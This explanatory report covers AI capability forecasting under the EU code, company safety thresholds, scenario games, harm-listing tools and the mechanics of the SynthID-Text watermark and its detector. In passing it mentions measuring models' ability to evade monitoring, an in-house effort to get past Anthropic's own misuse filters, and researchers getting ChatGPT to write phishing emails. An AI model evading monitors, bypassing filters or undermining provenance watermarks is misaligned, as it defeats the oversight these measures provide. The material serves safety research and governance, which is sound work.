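Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had one, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

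### The estimate that the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires companies that sign it to divide serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and to describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models".

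Companies may give an estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts they make jointly with other providers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of "between six and eighteen months" would probably be enough if the company gave its reasons. This clause does not require anyone to check later whether the estimate was right.

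The evaluation group METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies to copy, which includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Signatories send their full framework to the AI Office, but they have to publish at most a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore have given the AI Office careful probability estimates that no outsider has seen.

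The AI Office may not have been well placed to judge them either. When the chapter came out in 2025, the independent experts who had led its drafting complained that at the office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted a foresight unit staffed by people with a technical record in advanced AI.

### How three companies look ahead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on frequent testing than on forecasts tied to specific dates. They set a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous capability level and test often enough that a model should not go from one to the other between tests. This still involves a forecast, because they have to assume that capabilities will not increase by more than that gap before the next test.

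| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks ahead | Staff who prepare its Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Its Preparedness team, with an internal safety advisory group | Its own evaluation staff |
| How far ahead | To the next round of tests (2024 policy) | Long enough to prepare safeguards, with no fixed period (2023 policy) | To the next round of tests (2024 policy) |
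| How often | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles (2023 policy) | Tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning (2024 policy) |
| What the public sees | Risk Reports with redactions, and a roadmap of safety goals | A report on each major model's test results | Model cards and test reports |

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. All three companies have revised their frameworks since the dated versions in the table, so those entries show the approach but may not match the current rules. Anthropic set the interval between its Risk Reports when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*.

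OpenAI issued a forecast of this kind in February 2025, in its report on the research tool deep research. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its threshold in the near future. In July it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for that threshold switched on, as a precaution. The warning was useful and seems to have been about right, but it was imprecise, since "the near future" could also have meant two years.

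Google took a similar step in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alarm level for help with cyberattacks, though not the level it considers dangerous, so Google tested more often and sped up work on safeguards.

Anthropic has gone furthest in acting on a forecast. Its threshold for AI speeding up research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and in autumn 2026 it said it had met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's statements changed in the prospectus for its share sale. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the version of 10 November, it based its declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though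 the company was unsure. That statement is compatible with the declaration, which was about where the research is heading rather than a single model.

Outsiders cannot easily check the grounds for that declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

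### The forecasters OpenAI hired for GPT-4

OpenAI had tried a more formal exercise before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It worried that the release would make competitors hurry and cut corners on safety, which it called acceleration risk. It recruited forecasters with a good record in forecasting competitions and asked how changing features of the release, such as the timing, publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

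The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months to release GPT-4 would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI reported both predictions in the GPT-4 system card, its report on the model's risks. It added that, judging by recent releases, quiet publicity does little when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model, and it is unclear how much the forecast affected the date.

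This forecast concerned the effects of a release, whereas a safety framework mainly requires forecasts of what a model will be able to do. It was also nearly impossible to score, because the system card gave no probabilities and only one version of the release took place. Nobody could observe how competitors would have reacted to the other version.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score probability forecasts in 1950. In its usual form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

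(*p* − *o*)²

Suppose two people forecast in January whether a model will pass a threshold by the end of June. One gives it a 20 percent chance and the other 70 percent, and the model passes in May. The first forecaster scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, where lower is better. If the model had not passed, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by giving that answer every time.

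The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. If she claims to be certain it will happen, she expects 0.30, because there is a 30 percent chance that she is completely wrong.

The EU code's option of a probability distribution would fit this method well. A company could state the chance of passing its next tier by each of several dates, and anyone could score the answers afterwards. With a model that passes in May, it might look like this:

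| Deadline | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30 June | 45% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 30 September | 70% | 1 | 0.09 |

The average is 0.14. One such result could easily be luck, especially as all three answers depend on the same event. A company has only a few thresholds, so it would take years of forecasts, or a pool of forecasts from many companies, to show who forecasts well.

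### Dates without probabilities

None of the company forecasts above pairs a date with a probability. Outside their safety frameworks, companies have been more willing to name dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and compared such AI to Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, which he said the company might fail to reach. Neither statement included a probability.

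Anthropic's safety roadmap includes a forecast that can be scored, though it concerns the company's own work rather than what its models would be able to do. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own misuse filters that was at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence", and finished on 6 October 2026 (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). If "moderate confidence" meant 70 percent, the forecast earns a good Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). If it meant 50 percent, the score is 0.25, which is no better than guessing.

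A forecast would need a stable question as well as a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A forecast made that spring of when Anthropic would pass the old thresholds would have been hard to settle. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has passed a threshold. It activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out a danger, without determining whether the danger existed, so even a perfect record of its announcements would not show when the capability arrived.

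Forecasts can be made easier to check. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or a model's release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and calculated the score from that. For their own forecasts, the researchers chose a two-step method that started from the release date. They predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time. The forecast was a little high, although the researchers had worried that it was too cautious.

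Scores on a programming benchmark are much easier to forecast than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a company could publish forecasts for the tests it already uses to warn of dangerous capabilities, which would at least show how well it predicts the pace of progress.

### Training compute as a predictor

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute appeals to forecasters because a company decides how much to use before training starts, and to legislators because it is a single number. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with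 more than 10²⁶.

Some predictions of a model's performance from its training compute have been very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss, its average error in guessing the next token, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities did not follow a simple trend. For example, earlier models had done worse on one reasoning task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

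The link between compute and capability is looser across companies and years, because algorithms improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer dated 4 December 2026, discusses this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had generally been too high.

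A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more training compute than SB 53's threshold. Even so, a Claude model below the threshold would not count as a frontier model under the law's original definition, however capable it was. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations risks covering too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code had only 5 to 15 providers in mind for its strictest duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

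Loss might seem a better predictor, since it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and hold back at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is that the next stage, reinforcement learning, can add a great deal of ability while the loss hardly moves. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

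| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A forecaster going by loss alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest of the four models, but it came third. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit. This is a problem for a safety framework, where the upper limit matters most. The scores come from tests with different set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart.

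According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured capabilities have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why. Kaplan would replace a single limit with three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

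### The case for judgement

Numerical forecasts work best when there is a long record to extrapolate from and a clear test of the outcome, and dangerous capabilities often have neither. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If evaluators cannot agree on what a model can do today, a precise probability for what one will do by next June may mean very little.

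Extrapolating from the record can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A trend line drawn before then would have missed the acceleration. An engineer working on those methods might have expected it, though engineers can also guess wrong.

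A deeper objection is that forecasters can only put probabilities on events they have thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that many harms from advanced AI are still unimagined, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Their remedy comes from terrorism insurance, where the US government gives insurers a detailed fictional attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write such stories about AI and a separate group, trained in insurance, to estimate their probabilities and costs. They think that spelling out the steps would also reduce excessive fear, because some frightening stories look much less likely in detail.

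Their proposal needs numbers as well as judgement, and the EU code takes a broadly similar approach by combining an estimate with its reasons. The reasons matter because the Brier score treats errors in both directions alike, while their consequences for a company are very different. If the company prepares for a capability that arrives a year late, it has spent some money early. If the capability arrives a year before the safeguards, the company must hold the model back or run it without them. A 20 percent chance of passing a threshold by June can therefore be a good reason to start work in January, and starting then was not a mistake if the threshold has not been passed by June.

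## Scenario games and structured listing of harms

A company can use a forecast to decide when to have its safeguards ready. Companies and governments use other foresight exercises to learn what forecasts cannot show, such as whether the people in charge would know what to do in a crisis and which harms the safeguards should address. In a scenario game, people act out their response to an invented event. In structured harm listing, developers work through who might use a product and how it could hurt someone.

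### A tabletop exercise, turn by turn

A tabletop exercise is a scenario game that people play by talking, usually in less than a day. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three that RAND Europe ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They show the usual order of play:

1. **Roles.** Fifteen to twenty officials played members of a national cabinet.
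2. **Opening scenario.** Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks on a large scale. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer.
3. **Decisions.** The players had to decide whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis and how to deal with the developer. They could not assess the model's risks themselves, so they relied on what the developer told them.
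4. **New events.** In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appeared with few safeguards and with weights that anyone could download. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.
5. **Review.** The players identified what their governments should prepare before a real crisis.

Unlike a meeting, the exercise has a second turn that shows participants where their plans fail. If a plan depends on calling the developer, it might work in the first turn, but the people who wrote it will see it fail in the second.

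The officials had no agreed triggers for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate models, and a structured way to get information from developers. These findings are unsurprising, and the exercises were probably most useful because the officials discovered them for themselves. The exercises had identified a real gap, but RAND published the results on 1 July 2026, too soon before the attack on Hugging Face for anyone to close it. The EU reportedly learned about the attack from a blog post.

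### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition to build very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Their paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), draws on these games.

Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team makes up two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It commits to these choices before it knows what the others have done, and it may keep them secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice, and describes the new state of the world. The game leads up to "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming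 or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, whether it is safe depends partly on another dice roll.

AI companies arranged four of the games, insurers two, and think tanks and other non-profits seven. Another 22 were for academics, students or people on training courses, and three were for other groups. The remaining five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

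The facilitators grouped what they remembered into 12 recurring patterns. Several concern practices that AI companies now describe in their policies:

- Teams very often stole model weights or research secrets from each other.
- Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority themselves.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that the last generation of AI had already caused.
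- In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke it.
- No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

The last pattern is a poor basis for predicting what real companies would do, because the choice comes near the end of the game, when a team that holds back has little time left to benefit from its caution. Some teams paused earlier, and the facilitators report that this often led to a better ending. Real companies also have to consider customers and courts after deployment. Anthropic has delayed a training run, though only by weeks and with much less at stake than in the game's last turn.

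The rules account for some of the other patterns. The designers deliberately wrote them so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness was partly built into the game. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to get players to take fast progress seriously. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been closer to reality than their own estimates.

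Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports on about a quarter, so they relied heavily on memory. They had also compared notes for years, so their accounts are not independent.

The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. The Chinese government team took safety at least as seriously as the American one, but this finding may reflect how Western players imagine China more than it reflects China itself.

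### Exercises with AI companies

Very little is public about how AI companies perform in such exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the patterns they found across all the games combined, so readers cannot tell what happened in the four with AI companies.

In June 2024, the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, and practised sharing information and coordinating their response.

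CISA did not say at the time what the incident was, which is standard practice for tabletop exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The agency later posted the scenario on its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The page lists no findings from either exercise and no scenario for the second.

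Another company could therefore rerun the first exercise, but outsiders cannot tell how the participants did or what they changed afterwards. Outsiders can infer little about a four-hour exercise from OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack two years later, and without published findings they cannot know whether the participants had noticed a similar weakness. The need for secrecy is a good reason to delay publication until the companies have fixed any weaknesses, but it hardly justifies never publishing anything.

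Companies say little about their internal exercises. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that some safety frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, but he found none that described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

### A list for one imagined product

Listing harms takes less effort than a tabletop exercise, and a small team can do it before it has written much code. Teams usually list the ways people might use the product, then everyone each use affects, then what could go wrong for them. It helps to include high-stakes uses, deliberate misuse, and people who never chose to use the product.

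Suppose a company is building software that turns voicemails left at a doctor's surgery into one-line summaries for the receptionist. Part of its list might look like this:

| Use | Person affected | Harm | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist reads the summaries to decide whom to call first | A patient who mentions chest pain at the end of a long message about a prescription | The summary covers only the prescription, and nobody calls back that day | Search the full transcript for emergency symptoms and flag the message |
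| The same | A patient whose speech is slurred after a stroke | The software gets the name of a medicine wrong | Test the software on such voices, and send unclear recordings to a person |
| The surgery saves the summaries in patients' records | A teenager whose mother can see her record | The mother reads about a call she was not meant to know about | Keep summaries out of the record unless a doctor adds them |
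| A caller pretends to be a patient and changes a delivery address | The real patient | A stranger receives the medicine | Call the number on file before changing an address |
| The receptionist checks every summary against the recording | The receptionist | The work takes longer than it did before | Time the work in a trial before selling the product |

An entry has to be specific enough for an engineer to act on. If the first row read only "patient safety", it would be accurate, but an engineer would not know what to build. The harm in the last row is easy to miss because it falls on an employee and the software works as intended.

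The format also favors release, because every row ends with a countermeasure and a team can fill in the whole table without asking whether it should release the product at all. A sixth row might have no good countermeasure, and the team would need to have agreed beforehand what to do in that case.

### What the user studies measured

Several research teams have built tools that help people list possible harms. An early one, *Farsight* (2024), is for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports about AI products that went wrong and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit.

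The researchers tested it on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on a different product, using the full tool, a simpler version or an existing written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Those who had practised with the full tool listed 2.4 more harms on average than the first time, and those who had used the simpler version listed three more. Those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

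Raters scored how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average scores did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the quality had stayed the same, but the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With such noisy ratings, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

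Product teams usually discuss harms as a group, which Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, examined in ten workshops with 54 people from universities and companies. Some groups imagined that they were developing a chatbot companion, and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the groups had an AI assistant that could offer hints, sort ideas and find real incidents. Outside raters with legal or AI engineering jobs then scored the ideas, with these results:

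| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility of the risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of the risks (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Countermeasures listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Effectiveness of the countermeasures (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The assistant helped the groups that examined the chatbot, although their ideas were no more original. For the kidney system, the groups with AI proposed twice as many countermeasures, but the risks they listed were hardly more plausible and no more severe. Govers and colleagues suggest that people need to know a subject to build on the AI's hints. The study compared only three groups with the assistant and three without it for the chatbot, and two with two for the kidney system, so one unusually good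 group could account for much of a difference.

The participants mostly wanted the AI to organise their ideas and supply facts, and preferred to think of harms themselves first. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. One participant noticed that the group became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, which is worrying because product teams are often short of time.

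The study also asked how comfortable people would feel using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend. Those who had worked with the AI assistant averaged 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 for those who had not, and they were less anxious about the chatbot. The study counts this as an improvement, and it may be one if people had learned that the risks were manageable. But the groups with AI had also listed more than twice as many benefits, 68 to 29. A longer list of harms will not necessarily make a company's staff more cautious.

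The newest of these tools, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), uses a model trained to find which of 2,034 AI incident reports are most relevant to a new product. For an email marketing tool, the model picked a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording of the descriptions picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

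In a user study, 21 graduate students and researchers drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plan higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. Nobody else rated the plans, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

Tang and colleagues also report that their model's suggestions beat the simpler method's in 86.2 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, but it had also produced the relevance scores used to train the model, so the model had learned to make suggestions that GPT-4o rates highly. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of them. This supports the result, but a check by someone outside the team would be more convincing.

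Reading stories may also help people list a wider range of harms. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who had read short AI-written stories about health products spread their answers across all 17 types of harm. Among people who had not read them, 79 percent of the answers were about privacy or well-being.

### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

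Brainstorming depends on someone happening to think of the harm. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence often use a more systematic method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Mylius recommends for advanced AI. It has four stages:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software.
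3. For every instruction in the diagram, ask how it could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

In the voicemail product, the software gives one such instruction when it flags a message as urgent. In the third stage, the team asks what happens if the instruction is missing, is wrong, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. The software might fail to flag a message about chest pain, or flag so many routine messages that the receptionist starts to ignore the flags. It might also raise a flag after the surgery has closed, or remove one before anyone has called back. The table above covers only the first of these failures. A team that worked through the questions would find it much harder to overlook the other three.

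STPA takes longer than a workshop, and the result depends on the accuracy of the diagram. It is probably better at finding failures of control than harms from a product that works as intended, such as an essay writer that students use to cheat. A company could brainstorm possible losses first, then use STPA to trace how they might come about.

### Evidence of changed decisions

These exercises are meant to prevent harm, or at least to change what a company releases, but none of these studies reports that a game or a list did either. *Farsight* illustrates how its tool works with a fictional teacher, Rosa, who is developing a product that gives feedback on pupils' essays and abandons it after reading her list of harms.

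The best evidence of prevention comes from a Google pilot study of STPA that Mylius cites. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in a service. According to Google, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the start. That is a good result for so little work, but Google judged this in hindsight, and the study was about keeping a service running, not the harms of an AI model.

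The lack of evidence does not show that the exercises are useless, because prevented harms leave no record and companies rarely announce the products they gave up. The studies also took place outside real product decisions, so they were unlikely to find that an exercise had changed a release. A large company could test whether a harm-listing tool helps by randomly assigning half of its product teams to use it, then comparing how often each half changed a product before release and how many complaints each received afterwards. A small company could keep its list, note which entries led to a change, and check a year later whether the problems that occurred had been on it.

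Defenders of scenarios reply that they shouldn't be judged as forecasts. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers, stresses that scenarios "do not predict the future" and are meant to help people think about the uncertainties they may face. A hospital, for example, can rehearse for a power cut without forecasting one. The standard success story is Shell, whose scenario planning is widely credited with helping it get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount. But this is a single case, and people remember it because it went well.

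The reply is convincing for exercises that test a plan. The European officials learned that they had no agreed threshold for a crisis, which was worth knowing whether or not anything like FlowGPT ever appears. They can now set a threshold, and a second exercise could check whether it works. The argument is weaker for lists of harms, because writing down that a summary might omit chest pain gives no one practice unless someone has to act on it. Govers and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the discussion itself builds understanding and a safety culture, but they did not measure this.

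Scenario games can also teach the wrong lesson. Barnett and colleagues point out that scenarios are never neutral, because someone chooses which futures to describe. In 15 games of Intelligence Rising, most players were training for jobs in AI development or governance, and in another ten, most already worked in the field. A player who has watched agreements repeatedly collapse might work harder to design one that lasts, as the facilitators hope, or might decide that those who keep agreements lose out. In 2024 the facilitators had only their own impressions of how the game had changed players' minds, and a separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way.

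## The text watermark in Gemini and Claude

Foresight exercises mostly take place inside a company, so outsiders have little to examine. Millions of people read replies that contain a text watermark, but only someone with the company's secret key can detect it.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. Google DeepMind has published the method and the code, so anyone can try it on a model they can download. The keys are secret, and Anthropic has not published its exact settings.

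### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

A chatbot's software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number decides between them. The watermark replaces that random number with one that the company can recompute later.

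Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how this works for each new token:

1. **Seed.** The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens of the text and computes a number from them, the seed. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed, but without the key it is unpredictable.
2. **g-values.** From the seed, the software assigns each token in the vocabulary a series of scores called g-values. In the version the researchers mainly used, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
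3. **Candidates.** The software draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times.
4. **Tournament.** The candidates meet in random pairs. In each pair, the one with the higher first g-value goes through, and chance breaks any tie. The second g-value decides the next round, and so on until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

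A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates. Suppose the pairs are "grey" and "overcast", "grey" and "windy", "overcast" and "grey", and "damp" and "overcast", and that the words have these g-values:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three copies of "overcast" and one "windy" survive the first round. In the second, "windy" beats one "overcast", and the other two copies of "overcast" are paired with each other. In the final, "overcast" beats "windy", so the model writes "overcast". If the preceding four tokens had been different, the g-values would be different, and "grey" might win.

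The model's probabilities still determine which words enter the tournament. Anthropic gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure synonym for overcast that Claude would almost never use here. It would hardly ever be among the candidates, whatever its g-values.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Software can calculate the effect of the tournament without drawing the more than a billion candidates per token that 30 rounds would otherwise require. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the watermark increased the time per token by 0.57 percent. The method skips the watermark when the same four tokens recur in a reply, because repeating the same bias can lead the model into loops.

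### What the detector measures

For each token in a text, the detector recomputes the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, then looks up the token's g-values. The score is the average of these g-values. The detector does not need the model, so checking a text takes little compute.

Someone writing without the key cannot favour tokens with high g-values, so the g-values in unmarked text should average about 0.5. The average should be higher in watermarked text because the tournaments favour tokens with high g-values.

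A tournament with one round and two candidates is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and no other word is possible. There are four equally likely combinations of g-values:

| g-value of "grey" | g-value of "overcast" | Chance that the model writes "grey" | Chance that the chosen word has a g-value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
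| 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **62.5%** |

In the second row, "grey" can win only if both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time. Averaged over the four rows, the model writes "grey" half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the expected g-value of the chosen word is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general formula for one round, which comes from Google's analysis:

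expected g-value = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

Here *C* is the probability that two draws from the model's probabilities give the same word. With two equally likely words it is 0.5.

A single token is almost no evidence, since half of all tokens in unmarked text also have a g-value of 1. The evidence accumulates with length. The z-score expresses how far the average is above 0.5, relative to the variation expected by chance in *n* tokens:

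*z* = (average − 0.5) / (0.5/√*n*)

If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, 100 tokens would give a z-score of about 0.125/0.05, or 2.5. About one in 160 unmarked texts would score that high. With 400 tokens the z-score would be 5, which about one in 3.5 million unmarked texts would reach.

The signal is far weaker when one word is almost certain to come next. If one word has a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, *C* is 0.9802 and the expected g-value is about 0.505. Reaching a z-score of 2.5 would then take about 64,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" is right after "Principia", so the watermark can't influence the choice of word.

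Real prose contains both free and forced word choices. Each extra round adds less evidence per token than the one before, because every round uses up some of the available choice. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words. Text watermarks may therefore become harder to detect as models improve.

### The difference from green lists

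Much of the worry about quality comes from an older type of watermark, the green-list scheme. The key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually with a new division for each token. The software then raises the model's scores for all the green tokens by a fixed amount, and the detector counts how many green tokens appear. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) calls such schemes distortion-based because they change the probabilities the software uses to pick each token.

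The change matters most when one word is right and another is wrong. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99 percent, and being on the green list multiplies a word's odds by seven. If only the wrong word is green, its probability rises from 1 percent to 6.6 percent. Its average probability over all possible lists is about 2.2 percent, so the watermark more than doubles the error rate. In the one-round tournament, the wrong word's probability would be nearly 2 percent with some seeds and nearly zero with others, but the average would stay at exactly 1 percent.

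SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that uses more than two candidates in each match. This makes the mark easier to detect but changes the probabilities. Google uses the neutral setting in Gemini. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which suggests that it uses the neutral setting too.

Even the neutral setting makes replies to the same question more alike, although it preserves the probabilities for each reply taken alone. Someone who asks for a slogan ten times might get slightly less variety, but someone who asks for only one answer would never notice.

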